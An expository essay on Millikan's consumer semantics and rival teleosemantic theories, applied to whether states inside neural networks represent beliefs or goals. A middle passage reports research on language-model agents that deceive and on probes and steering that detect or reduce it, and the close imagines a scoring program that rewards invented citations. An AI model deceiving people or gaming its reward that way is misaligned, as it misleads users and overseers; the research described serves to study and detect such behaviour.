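# When a neural network represents a belief or a goal: consumer semantics and the evidence from inside models

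## What is the difference between carrying information about something and representing it?

A representation is a state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it, as a map can be wrong about a coastline. Philosophers of mind have long asked how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing in a brain, comes to stand for anything. The question now arises for neural networks too, because researchers find patterns of numbers inside language models and describe them as what a model "believes" or "wants". According to consumer semantics, a theory that the philosopher Ruth Millikan has developed since the 1980s, a state comes to stand for something through the way other parts of the system use it.

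In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher feeds a network 100 sentences, 50 true and 50 false, and watches a single unit, which is one of the many numbers the network computes. The unit is active for 45 of the true sentences and 5 of the false ones. Using this correlation alone, someone who can see the unit but not the sentences can correctly guess whether a sentence is true 90% of the time.

Information theory puts a figure on this. The entropy of a variable, H, measures in bits how uncertain its value is. The mutual information between two variables, I, is the drop in uncertainty about one of them that comes from learning the other. With S for whether the sentence is true and R for whether the unit is active:

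H(S) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit

H(S | R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) ≈ 0.53 bits

The 0.9 is the share of true sentences among those that activate the unit, 45 out of 50. Of the 50 that don't activate it, 45 are false. The calculation also works in reverse, from the sentence's truth to the unit's activity. The unit is active for 50 of the 100 sentences, so H(R) is also 1 bit. Learning that a sentence is true leaves a 0.9 chance that the unit is active, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is again 0.53 bits. The match does not depend on these particular numbers. If 25 false sentences activated the unit instead of 5, the mutual information would drop to about 0.15 bits in both directions.

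*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives two finer measures from mutual information: sensitivity, which divides it by the entropy of the feature, and specificity, which divides it by the entropy of the neural response. In the lopsided case these are 0.15 and 0.17. Swapping the labels "feature" and "response" swaps the two values, so they do not show which side is about which either. The unit and the truth of the sentences carry half a bit of information about each other, but nobody thinks that a fact about France represents the state of a network. The amount of information also does not determine what a signal would mean, since a unit with the opposite pattern, active for 5 true sentences and 45 false ones, carries the same 0.53 bits.

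*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a usage, common in machine learning, on which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. In this sense a heart rate represents excitement, and causes represent their effects as much as effects represent their causes. This lets an engineer ask how compactly a layer encodes its input without first deciding what the layer is about. Baker and colleagues also describe two more demanding usages, one requiring that the information be in a form the system could use and the other that the system does use it. They decline to rank the three. The loose usage becomes a problem only when someone moves from it to claims about belief, because beliefs can be false and carrying information does not explain how a state could be false.

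### Vehicle, content and error

Adding causation to the loose account gives the relation a direction, because the sentence causes the unit's activity and not the reverse. The unit would then be about the sentence. But causation doesn't account for the ten sentences that broke the pattern, and these matter more than the other ninety.

A representation has a vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. In the example, the vehicle is the unit's activity and the proposed content is that the sentence is true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers who study the insides of networks often blur the two. Their word "feature" sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. Which contents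 a model has learned to represent is a separate question from whether single units or larger patterns carry them.

A representation is in error when its content doesn't match the thing it is aimed at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The vehicle is a state of the person's brain, the target is the paper, and the content is *cat*. The paper caused the brain state, so if the content were simply whatever caused the state, the person would not be wrong.

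Causal accounts have trouble explaining such mistakes. If the unit's content is whatever activates it, and five false sentences activated it, then its content is "true, or one of those five" and it made no mistake about them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that no amount of covariance between states and stimuli will solve it. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies a standard example to networks. If a cow seen at night triggers the "horse" activations, a purely statistical reading must take them to mean "horse, or cow at night", which makes them correct about the cow.

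Better experiments remove some of the uncertainty. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experimenter who uses only apples that redden as they ripen, so a brain response that tracks colour seems to track ripeness. Testing apples that stay green when ripe would expose the mistake. Similarly, a researcher could include unfamiliar truths and familiar falsehoods to check whether the unit tracks truth or only familiarity. But such controls only help researchers choose between candidate features. They don't establish that a response that departs from the chosen feature is an error rather than just an exception to the correlation.

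Most philosophers call a state a representation only if it could be wrong. It need not ever be wrong, but there must be a standard it could fail to meet. One reason for this requirement is that people use representations to explain failures. Baker and colleagues describe a person in prism glasses that flip the visual scene, who reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system carries as much information as before, so a loss of information cannot explain the mistake, but a misrepresented location can. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a small network that has to judge whether two shapes are the same. When it outputs the wrong label, an internal state that misrepresents the shapes as the same may help to explain why. Another reason is that a state that fitted whatever caused it would rule nothing out, so calling it accurate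 would only mean that it had a cause.

It is hard to say where the standard comes from. Teleological theories, such as Millikan's, derive it from function, since a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. One reader of the dialogue preferred to look at predictions. On this view, the "horse" activation is mistaken if it leads the observer to expect a horse when someone switches on a flashlight. This avoids any appeal to history, but the same problem arises for expectations, which also need content before they can be wrong.

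### Direction of fit

Some representations can fail to match the world without being mistaken. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping in town with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the list has butter on it but the basket holds margarine. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the contrast, if the list is the detective's, the mistake is in the list, and he corrects it. If it is the shopper's, the mistake is in the shopping, and crossing out "butter" would not fix it.

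Philosophers distinguish descriptive from directive representations by their direction of fit. A descriptive representation, such as a belief, is supposed to match the world, and it is true or false. A directive representation, such as a desire or an intention, is supposed to bring the world to match it, and it is satisfied or not. The difference lies in how the representation is used, since its form and its statistical relation to the world can be the same in both cases. A shopping list and a record of what the shopper bought may contain the same words in the same order. Similarly, a thermostat's reading and its setting both agree closely with the room's temperature when the heating works well, but the reading is a description and the setting is an instruction because of the part each plays in the device.

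### Networks in outline

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The network learns the weights during training, and they normally stay fixed afterward. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input, so they change with the input.

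Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. The usual design, the transformer, turns each token into a list of numbers, or vector, and refines it layer by layer (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information from "class" into the vector for "it". Each layer adds its result to the vector it received. The running total at each token is called the residual stream, and researchers often read or alter activations there.

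Training requires a measure of failure, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. After "To be or not to", the loss is small if the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9 and large if it gave 0.01. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight at once, how a slight change would affect the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. A weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step.

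Pre-training repeats this over a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on chosen material, such as sample conversations or answers that people have ranked, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing text. No one writes a belief or a goal into the weights at any stage. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

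Researchers have two main tools for investigating this difference in neural networks. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a property, such as the truth of a sentence, from a network's activations. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the network runs, to change what it does. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, as in the example of the unit and the 100 sentences. Steering adds evidence about how the activations affect the network's behavior.

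### What claims about knowing and lying assume

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Much of its vocabulary is psychological. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers define deception, sycophancy and scheming in terms of a model's beliefs and intentions. A model that outputs a falsehood may be lying or mistaken, and the remedies differ. It can be hard to tell which from the model's words alone, so this is one reason to examine its internals.

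*Telling FIBS* (2026) studies probes for detecting deception. It aims to detect knowing falsehoods, which requires that the model believe the statement false. Because belief is difficult to establish in general, as the paper concedes, it uses working criteria. Under one of these, a model believes a statement if it achieves low loss on a training corpus where low loss requires internalising that statement. This makes the detector testable, but the word "internalising" does not specify what state inside the model, if any, constitutes the belief.

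Other studies start from the activations. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that, well before the decisive step, the internal states of language-model agents differ between runs that end honestly and runs that end in deception, and that intervening on those states shifts later behaviour towards honesty. The subtitle asks whether deception has "already been represented", and in the loose sense it has. But an early stage of a process can predict and influence the outcome without having the outcome as its content, just as dark clouds predict and produce rain without being about rain. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) makes a narrower claim. Information about the correct answer remained decodable in one model just before it gave a deceptive reply, but the study does not conclude that the signal was a belief or that it caused the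 reply.

Claims of this kind conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether the state is a representation; if it is, what its content is; and whether the system holds that content as a belief, as a goal, or in some other way.

For the unit in the example, answering yes to the first question would require a standard by which its response to the five false sentences was an error. The second question would still be open, since the standard might concern truth, what most people accept, or what reference books tend to print. Answering both would still leave the third open. A model writing a story set on a flat Earth may need a state with the content that the Earth is flat to keep the plot consistent, without believing that it is. A model planning how to prevent a flood needs to represent the flood, even though the flood is not its goal.

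## What does consumer semantics say?

Millikan's theory belongs to teleosemantics, the group of theories that use function to define what counts as error. She presented it in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and, more briefly, in the essay "Biosemantics" (1989). The theory is called consumer semantics because it derives a state's content from the needs of its consumer, the mechanism that the state guides.

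### Functions and Normal conditions

A thing's proper function is the effect that explains why things of its type persisted or multiplied. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) describes two ways a thing can get one. First, it can be a copy of earlier things that had the effect, and exist partly because they had it. Human hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the genes for hearts to spread. Second, it can be produced by a device that has a function and normally performs it by making things of that sort. A chameleon's skin changes to match its background, and each new pattern has the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has ever displayed that pattern. A belief that nobody has held before can have a function in the same way.

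A thing can have a function it cannot perform. A broken can opener is still for opening cans. The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function differently, as whatever the part currently contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On this definition, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a heart that can no longer pump has lost the function of pumping. Millikan accepts that clouds function as rain producers but denies that they have a purpose.

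A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye. The rare successes explain why animals have the reflex.

Normal conditions, which Millikan writes with a capital N, are those that helped past members of a type perform their function. They can be rare. Most sperm never come near an egg, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for fertilization because an egg was there whenever fertilization happened. To keep the list short, Millikan includes only the conditions in the least detailed explanation that covers most past successes. For a heart, that explanation includes a supply of oxygen and regular electrical impulses, but not where the oxygen came from.

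### The beaver's splash

A beaver that detects danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers that hear the splash take cover. *Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013) applies the theory to this case. The producer is the slapping beaver, or the mechanism inside it that makes the slap. The consumers are the beavers that hear the splash, or their response mechanisms. The function of their response is to get them away from danger, since that effect explains why the behavior spread. Taking cover could have this effect only when danger was nearby. Danger is therefore a Normal condition for the consumers' success, and Millikan takes the splash to represent it.

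Fleeing beavers also needed oxygen, so consumer semantics must also explain why the splash doesn't represent oxygen. Millikan appeals to a mapping rule, which pairs each possible state of the signal with a possible state of the world. A splash at a given time and place corresponds to danger at that time, near that place, but nothing about the splash varies with the oxygen in the air. Honeybee dances follow a richer rule, in which the angle and length of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, so a dance can represent a location that no earlier dance has.

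Now suppose a beaver slaps its tail at a drifting log. The splash is false, because it is supposed to coincide with danger and there is none. The log caused the splash, but the content does not become "danger or drifting log", because diving away from logs never helped any beaver. The theory avoids the disjunction problem because it bases a signal's content on what made the response to it succeed, whatever causes the signal on a particular occasion.

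The splash can still mean danger even if most splashes are false alarms. Suppose beavers dive at 100 splashes, of which only 10 coincide with a predator. Each dive loses one unit of feeding time, and each escape from a predator is worth 50 units. The 100 dives lose 100 units and the 10 escapes gain 500, for a net gain of 400. If p is the share of alarms that are true, b the benefit of an escape and c the feeding time lost to a dive, diving is worthwhile when pb > c. Here, that means more than 2% of alarms must be true. Because all of the benefit comes from the true alarms, an explanation of why beavers respond to splashes has to mention danger, even though danger is absent nine times out of ten.

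A false representation can also lead to success by luck. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan imagines bees that follow a dance towards a spot with no nectar and happen to find some on the way. The dance is still false. Such accidents don't change what dances represent, even if they sometimes happened to ancestral bees, because they aren't part of the single explanation that covers most of the past successes. A true dance can also fail to help, for example if there is a bee trap in the way.

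### The frog's prey

A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark things that move past its eyes. Its visual system, the producer, produces a state that depends on where the thing is, and its prey-catching system, the consumer, responds by aiming and snapping. Ancestral prey-catching systems helped frogs survive by feeding them, which required food where the tongue landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Millikan's view that the state therefore represents frog food at that place. If the frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, the state is false, even though the frog's eyes and tongue are working properly.

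Jerry Fodor objected that one could just as well say that the state represents small, dark, moving things, in which case the frog made no mistake about the dirt. Teleosemanticists reply that catching dirt has never benefited frogs. But catching a fly doesn't benefit a frog either unless the frog swallows and digests it, so by the same reasoning the state might represent a source of nutrients, or even an aid to reproduction, rather than a fly.

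David Papineau, who developed a theory of this type at the same time as Millikan, proposes to stop the slide by distinguishing the function specific to a component from the functions it shares with others (Papineau 2016, *Teleosemantics*). A heart that pumps has performed its own function even if the lungs fail to put oxygen in the blood. Likewise, the prey-catching system has performed its function once it has caught the fly, whatever happens in the stomach. Papineau concludes that the state represents a flying insect. This excludes the stomach and the bloodstream but differs slightly from Millikan's "frog food", so the case leaves some doubt about how finely the theory determines content.

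Another critic pointed out that an infected fly would not have helped the frog, so perhaps the state represents uninfected food. Millikan's mapping requirement excludes infection from the content because the frog's visual system cannot systematically vary its states with infection. It is less clear whether the theory can exclude the light reflected from the fly, since no frog ever caught a fly without it.

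### Beliefs, desires and the hen's call

Neither the splash nor the frog's state is a belief. Millikan defines the two directions of fit, that of beliefs and that of desires, by how a representation relates to its consumer. A representation is directive if it has the proper function of guiding its consumer to bring about the condition that would satisfy it. It is descriptive if the consumer, guided by it in the proper way, can succeed as designed only when the representation's truth condition holds.

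Millikan's example of a descriptive representation is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. There has to be an umbrella in the closet if the belief is to help someone stay dry, and also if it is to help them work out whether Susan returned the umbrella. The belief can contribute to any number of actions and inferences, but they all require the umbrella to be there if they are to succeed by design. In *Troubles with Wagner's Reading of Millikan*, a short reply to another critic, she adds that beliefs never have the proper function of producing any specific behavior.

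The desire to keep off the rain is directive. Its function is to move the person to stay dry, and it is satisfied when the person does. Millikan allows that most desires may go unsatisfied. Some, like the desire to square the circle, cannot be satisfied. Desires get their content from how the systems that make and use them work when everything goes as it did in the successes that preserved those systems.

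On this account, a state acquires its content together with its role as a description or an instruction. Millikan writes, "There is no such thing as content without mood or attitude." What a state represents is therefore connected to whether it describes or directs, but calling a state descriptive doesn't imply that it is a belief.

One state can also be both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. The call's function is to get them to come and eat, which makes it directive. It fulfils that function only if there is food where she calls, which makes it descriptive too. Its two contents are roughly "come here now and eat" and "here's food now". Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. The beaver's splash is another example, since it represents danger and directs other beavers to take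 cover.

Millikan considers a pushmi-pullyu representation more primitive than a belief or a desire, and not simply the two joined together. An animal with separate beliefs and desires can use them only by combining them, so it must be able to draw practical inferences. The chicks don't need this ability because the call connects directly with their movement. Millikan suspects that human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu representations. An intention to travel on Friday guides the traveller's actions, and the traveller can also treat the trip as a fact when making other plans.

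In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), Marc Artiga argued that Millikan's theory turns every representation into a pushmi-pullyu. Every representation has a consumer with some effect to bring about, and the representation gets descriptive content because the consumer's success depends on some state of the world. But the representation is also supposed to help the consumer bring about the effect, and this appears to be all that directive content requires. If so, pure beliefs and pure desires are impossible. Artiga considers this a serious problem, because the main attraction of pushmi-pullyu representations was that they seemed able to explain how pure beliefs and desires arose.

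One response is that a belief such as the one about the umbrella has no fixed effect. Artiga anticipates this and argues that the theory can identify a single condition as the content only if it starts from a definite set of effects whose success depended on that condition. The set may be large, but the representation is supposed to produce the effects in it, so it still has directive content.

Millikan replies that Artiga misunderstood her position and left out features of it that are incompatible with his conclusion. Her account of directive representations does include a requirement that he leaves out. Variations in a directive state are supposed to produce corresponding variations in the outcome, as Ryder and colleagues explain with the example of motor cortex. The hen's call meets this requirement, because the chicks go to wherever she calls from. The umbrella belief doesn't meet it,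 because if the belief were about the car instead of the closet, a person who wanted the umbrella would go to the car, but a person who didn't want it would stay put. So helping a consumer to act isn't enough to make a state an instruction, although Artiga's argument depends on the claim that it is.

### Dretske and Papineau

Fred Dretske's rival theory, developed in the 1980s, starts from information. For Dretske, a state indicates a condition if, given suitable background circumstances, the probability of the condition is 1 whenever the state occurs. The unit in the earlier example does not meet this standard, because a few false sentences also activated it. Indication leaves no room for error, so Dretske added the idea of function, which a state can have and still fail to perform. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it acquires that function when learning or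 evolution recruits it because it indicates the condition.

Dretske considered bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria along the earth's magnetic field, down into the low-oxygen mud where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upward to their deaths. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Dretske saw that whether this is misrepresentation depends on the magnets' function. It is if they are supposed to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if they are only supposed to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. According to consumer semantics, their function is to indicate the mud, because swimming along a magnetic field helped the bacteria only when it took them away from oxygen.

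Millikan also denies that indicating could be a function. A thing's function is one of its effects, but whether a state carries information depends on how it came about and what else is true. A general correlation would require other people's visual systems to produce their response to red only when red is there, and she points out that her own visual system cannot have the job of ensuring that.

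Papineau agrees with Millikan that content depends on what a state leads to, but he starts with desires. In the early version of his theory, a desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. A belief's content is then what must be true for the actions it prompts to satisfy the desire behind them. For example, a desire for food and a belief might together lead someone to go to the fridge. Going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge, so that is the content of the belief.

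New desires are a problem for this approach because they have no history of producing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a desire to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns. Papineau can answer that such desires are built from concepts that got their contents in older ones, though he then has to explain which desires are basic. In his later version, Papineau allows any component with a specific function to serve as the consumer, which matters for systems that process information but may not want anything. For example, a mechanism that builds representations of whole objects can give content to an edge detector's states without involving a desire.

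### Do consumers need information?

The frog's eyes respond to small, dark, moving things, which were often nutritious in the frog's surroundings, but they cannot detect nutrition itself. Ryder and colleagues report that Peter Godfrey-Smith sees a general problem here. A state may be triggered by one condition and be useful only because that condition usually accompanies another. On Millikan's theory, the state's content is the second condition, however far it is beyond what the producer can track. In the best-known case, Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, creatures respond to red and thereby avoid predators they may never have seen.

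Nicholas Shea's remedy in *Consumers Need Information* (2007) is to require that a state also carry correlational information about whatever it represents. He notes that people often explain success by pointing to a true representation. In Papineau's example, someone catches lobsters because of a true belief about which bay the lobsters are in. But if the truth condition of a simple signal is just whatever condition made the response succeed, explaining an animal's success by the truth of its signal amounts to saying that the conditions for success were present, which is hardly an explanation. If the signal must also correlate with its content, the explanation includes a further fact about how the animal is connected to its surroundings.

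Karen Neander goes further and derives the content of sensory states from the function of their producer. On her view, sensory systems have the function of responding to certain features by producing certain states, so the frog's state represents a small, dark, moving thing. This fits the practice of vision scientists, who generally assume that the visual system represents an object's visible features before any hidden ones.

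Millikan replies with an example of a belief that is true by accident. Someone infers from faulty evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, and Dennett happens to be there. The belief carries no information about Dennett, but it guides action as well as if it did. Millikan concludes that selection favours the producers of representations for making true ones, whether or not those carry information.

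Millikan also places a requirement on the producer. In *A Bet With Peacocke* she explains that "Biosemantics" had left this requirement out, though it was already in her 1984 book. A state has content only if its producer was designed to make states that fit the rule the consumer relies on, and only if past producers had some systematic way of doing so. Past producers could have failed most of the time, as long as they succeeded under some conditions often enough to matter for selection. A producer that meets this requirement will normally create some correlation between its states and the world, so Shea's condition would exclude few ordinary cases. The dispute with Neander is harder to resolve, because the frog's state correlates with both food and small dark things, and information alone does not determine which of them the state represents.

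### Three claims about use

Appeals to "use" can mean that a state must be used in order to represent anything, that its use determines what it represents, or that selection must have kept the state for that use. Millikan accepts all three claims, but each can be held without the others. Dretske's mature theory requires that a state was recruited to cause movement, so use is necessary, but the state's content comes from what it indicates. Neander requires a history of selection and holds that sensory content comes from the producer's response.

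Other theories also explain content by use, but without appealing to history. In success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927, a belief's truth condition is the set of circumstances in which the actions it leads to satisfy the person's desires. Signalling theories treat messages between senders and receivers in much the same way. Papineau notes that both take the relevant desires or ends as given, whether or not evolution produced them.

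This last difference is between present use and selected use. A state has a present use when its current causal effect on later processing fits the content someone ascribes to it. It has a selected use when it has that effect because evolution, learning or training kept it for doing so. Saying that "downstream systems use it that way" describes a present use, but Millikan's theory requires a selected use.

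A mechanism can have a function that it can no longer perform. If a beaver goes deaf, its response mechanism still has the function of reacting to splashes, although splashes no longer affect it. A mechanism can also work normally without having a proper function. Millikan imagines an exact double of a person, similar to the philosophers' Swampman, that forms by chance from scattered molecules. Its heart pumps and its eyes guide its steps, but none of its parts has a proper function, because nothing in its past explains why they are there. Millikan accepts this result. In her view, a suitable present organization is only evidence of function, as red litmus paper is only evidence of acid.

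Defenders of present use reply that a system's history of selection makes no difference to what it will do next. If a state reliably leads to success when a certain condition holds, people can use that pattern to predict and explain the system's behavior, wherever the pattern came from. Papineau grants that someone could define representation this way, but he sees no gain in it. He argues that every actual system that represents has a history of selection, and that investigators need that history to tell a mechanism's important effects from its incidental ones. The argument is persuasive for animals, in which complex and useful organization practically never arises by accident. It gives less guidance when someone can produce at will an effect that selection did not help preserve.

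The choice between present use and selected use also affects what can count as an error. On a theory of present use, a belief can count as false when it leads to actions that fail to satisfy a desire, provided that something else determines what the desire is for. The theory is harder to apply when the consumer is broken, because a broken consumer's present effects no longer show what it was supposed to do. Selected use still supplies a standard in that case, but it takes more evidence to establish. Suppose a researcher switches off the unit from the earlier example and the network's answer changes from "true" to "false". This shows that the unit currently affects the answer, but training may have kept the connection because the unit tracked truth or because it tracked familiar wording, or the connection may be a by-product that training never favoured.

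## Which parts of a trained network could be producers and consumers?

Consumer semantics requires one mechanism that produces a state (the vehicle) and another that the state guides. In the sentence about the student who chose an easy class, the vehicle could be the vector at "class". The producer could be the early layers that compute that vector, and the consumer could be the later layers that use it at the word "it". These roles are relative, since the layer that consumes one state also produces the next. Every later layer can read what an early layer added to the residual stream, so one state can have dozens of consumers.

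The last consumer inside the network is the output step, which converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop makes the network a consumer of its own output. If a model works through a sum in writing, the digits it writes early affect those it writes later.

In this loop, the way the network uses its own outputs now can differ from the use that training selected. During pre-training, the network predicts each token from text that already exists, so its own guesses never become its input, and training cannot favour a guess for its effect on later ones. Training that scores whole answers written by the model can favour a guess for that effect. With attention, even pre-training adjusts the vector at "class" for what it contributes to predictions at later words.

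A probe isn't a consumer in Millikan's sense. A researcher attaches it after training, so its ability to read the network's states doesn't explain why they have their present form.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with a producer and a consumer has one weight for each:

h = w₁x

y = w₂h

L = (y − t)²/2

Here x is the input, h the internal state, y the output, t the target output and L the loss. Let x = 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and t = 3. Then h = 0.5, y = 1 and L = 2. To find how the loss depends on the producer's weight, gradient descent multiplies the effects along the path from w₁ to the loss:

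∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t) · w₂ · x = (1 − 3) · 2 · 1 = −4

The gradient on the consumer's weight is (y − t) · h = −1. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.9 and w₂ to 2.1. The output becomes 1.89 and the loss falls to about 0.62.

If w₂ instead starts at 0, the output doesn't depend on h. The gradient on w₁ is (0 − 3) · 0 · 1 = 0, so training doesn't change the producer at this step, even though the error is larger than before. The consumer's weight can still change, because its gradient is (0 − 3) · 0.5 = −1.5. One step raises it to 0.15, and at the next step the producer's gradient is about −0.44. If w₂ had started at −2, the producer's gradient would have been +8, and training would have lowered w₁ instead of raising it.

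Training therefore adjusts a producer only through a consumer that already reads it, and the direction of the adjustment depends on how the consumer reads it. This fits Millikan's requirement that producers and consumers be designed to work together. It also distinguishes states that training has shaped from states that only carry information. Suppose the network had another unit that computed 0.7x but had no connection to the output. A probe could recover x perfectly from the unit's activity, but 0.7 would just be the weight's random initial value, which training had never changed.

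The example does not show that training selects for one effect over its correlates. Suppose h depends on two inputs, each with its own weight. Input a is 1 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, and input b is 1 for sentences with familiar wording and 0 for the rest. The gradients on their weights are (y − t) · w₂ · a and (y − t) · w₂ · b. If all the true sentences in the training data are familiar and all the false ones unfamiliar, a always equals b, so the gradients are identical and training does not favour truth over familiarity. Only sentences on which a and b differ, such as unfamiliar truths, can change one weight without the other, and even then the network may end up using both inputs.

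The case in which w₂ starts at 0 bears on an objection that Wu (2026) raises against teleosemantics and several other theories in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Wu accepts teleosemantics as an account of what determines a representation's content, but objects to using it to explain how a system that had no representations came to have some. Wu grants that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but argues that teleosemantics applies to a state only if the rest of the system already uses that state to guide behavior. The theory therefore assumes the kind of use whose origin needs explaining.

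In the two-weight network, nothing uses h at first, but one step later something does, because h was not zero and using it lowers the loss. This explanation doesn't describe the consumer as sensitive to content, so the first use of a state need not be a use of its content. Wu could reply that the result is only a "statistical encoding", a state tuned to regularities in the data. A representation in Wu's sense must also be able to fail in a way that the system's own organization recognizes. A program outside the network calculates the error y − t, and a deployed model usually runs without that program. But Millikan's frog doesn't recognize its mistake about the speck of dirt either, so Wu's requirement is stricter than Millikan's. Part of the charge does hold for networks, because someone had to supply the target, the loss and the connection from h to y before training could begin.

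### Is training a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe training as a form of artificial selection. Weight settings that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that raise fitness do, so one can see the finished weights as having functions. They acknowledge an important difference in that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves weights toward lower loss. Gradient descent raised w₁ from 0.5 to 0.9 by calculating which change would reduce the loss, not by having a network with a weight of 0.9 compete with the original and win.

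This matters if a function has to be an effect that earlier things of the same type actually had. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a looser definition, in which Z is the function of X if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wright meant "does" to cover past, present and future effects. His definition could therefore include a weight that has its value because of an effect the algorithm calculated in advance.

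However, Wright's definition is too loose. He later conceded that it would give a function to a man's grip on an electrified pole if the current keeps him from letting go. Similarly, many neural networks contain units that output zero whenever the sum of their inputs is negative. If that sum is negative for every training example, the gradients on the unit's weights are always zero and the weights never change. The unit keeps outputting zero because it outputs zero, so the definition would wrongly make this its function. Wright amended his definition to require that the effect be beneficial, which for a network might mean that it lowers the loss.

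Another difficulty is that selection normally works on a population, whereas training adjusts a single network. Justin Garson has proposed that selection can occur without reproduction, as long as some things last longer than others because of their effects. This would cover a brain that keeps some connections between neurons and loses others. Something similar happens in networks, since many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, and a weight keeps its size only if the gradient keeps restoring it. But this kind of selection still needs a population. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, suspects that the hardest part of applying Garson's idea to a learning mechanism is showing that such a population exists. It is doubtful that the weights of one network form a population, because they cooperate more than they compete.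 In the example, w₁ contributed nothing while w₂ was 0.

In Nicholas Shea's theory, three processes can stabilize a behavior and so determine what counts as success: natural selection, contribution to an individual's own survival, and learning from feedback. The last two do not require a population. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this theory to training. In pre-training, the weights change only in response to the gap between the predicted token and the actual one, so a false continuation counts as a success if it is the probable one. When people rate a model's answers for honesty and helpfulness, an answer can be rated lower because it is false. Williams concludes that such fine-tuning can give a model the task of producing true answers, while pre-training alone gives it the task of producing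 probable text. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, likewise hold that some internal states persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that accurate answers depend on.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its force when systems are selected for producing adequate language. This objection mainly concerns which functions training can confer, and whether they involve the world beyond text. It does not show that training confers no functions.

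### States that no network has had before

Even if training gives functions to the weights, it cannot have selected the activations that a new sentence produces, because they did not exist during training. Critics have raised a similar objection to teleosemantics for decades, since evolution cannot have selected thoughts about microwave ovens. Roloff replies that a new state can derive a function from the mechanism that produces it, as a chameleon's new skin pattern does. The mechanism has what Millikan calls a relational function, the function of producing something that has a certain relation to something else. For example, a mechanism for forming concepts could have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just encountered, including democracy.

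A layer could also have the relational function of producing states that vary with the input in the way later layers need. Given a new sentence, it would then produce a new state with a derived function. But a mechanism's products inherit functions only if the mechanism has one, so derived functions explain novel activations only if something has already given the weights a function.

Millikan's theory offers another way to assign functions to the weights, which does not require training to be a form of selection. People built the training procedure to produce networks that do certain things, so the procedure has a function, and the weights can inherit functions from it. The weights' functions then depend partly on what people wanted the training for.

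The two approaches can disagree. Garson and Papineau describe how drugs such as nicotine release dopamine directly, so that the brain reinforces drug-taking as if it had been rewarded. They argue that the reinforced connections acquire their own function, which is to make the person seek the drug. Roloff replies that the connections still inherit functions from the normal conditioning system, because a mechanism's products can have its functions even when something has gone wrong in making them. False beliefs, for example, are still beliefs. The same disagreement would arise if developers wanted accurate answers but used a scoring program that rewarded any answer with many citations, real or invented. The parts of the network that invent citations would be performing their function if retention confers functions, but failing to perform it if the weights inherit their functions from the purpose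 of the training.

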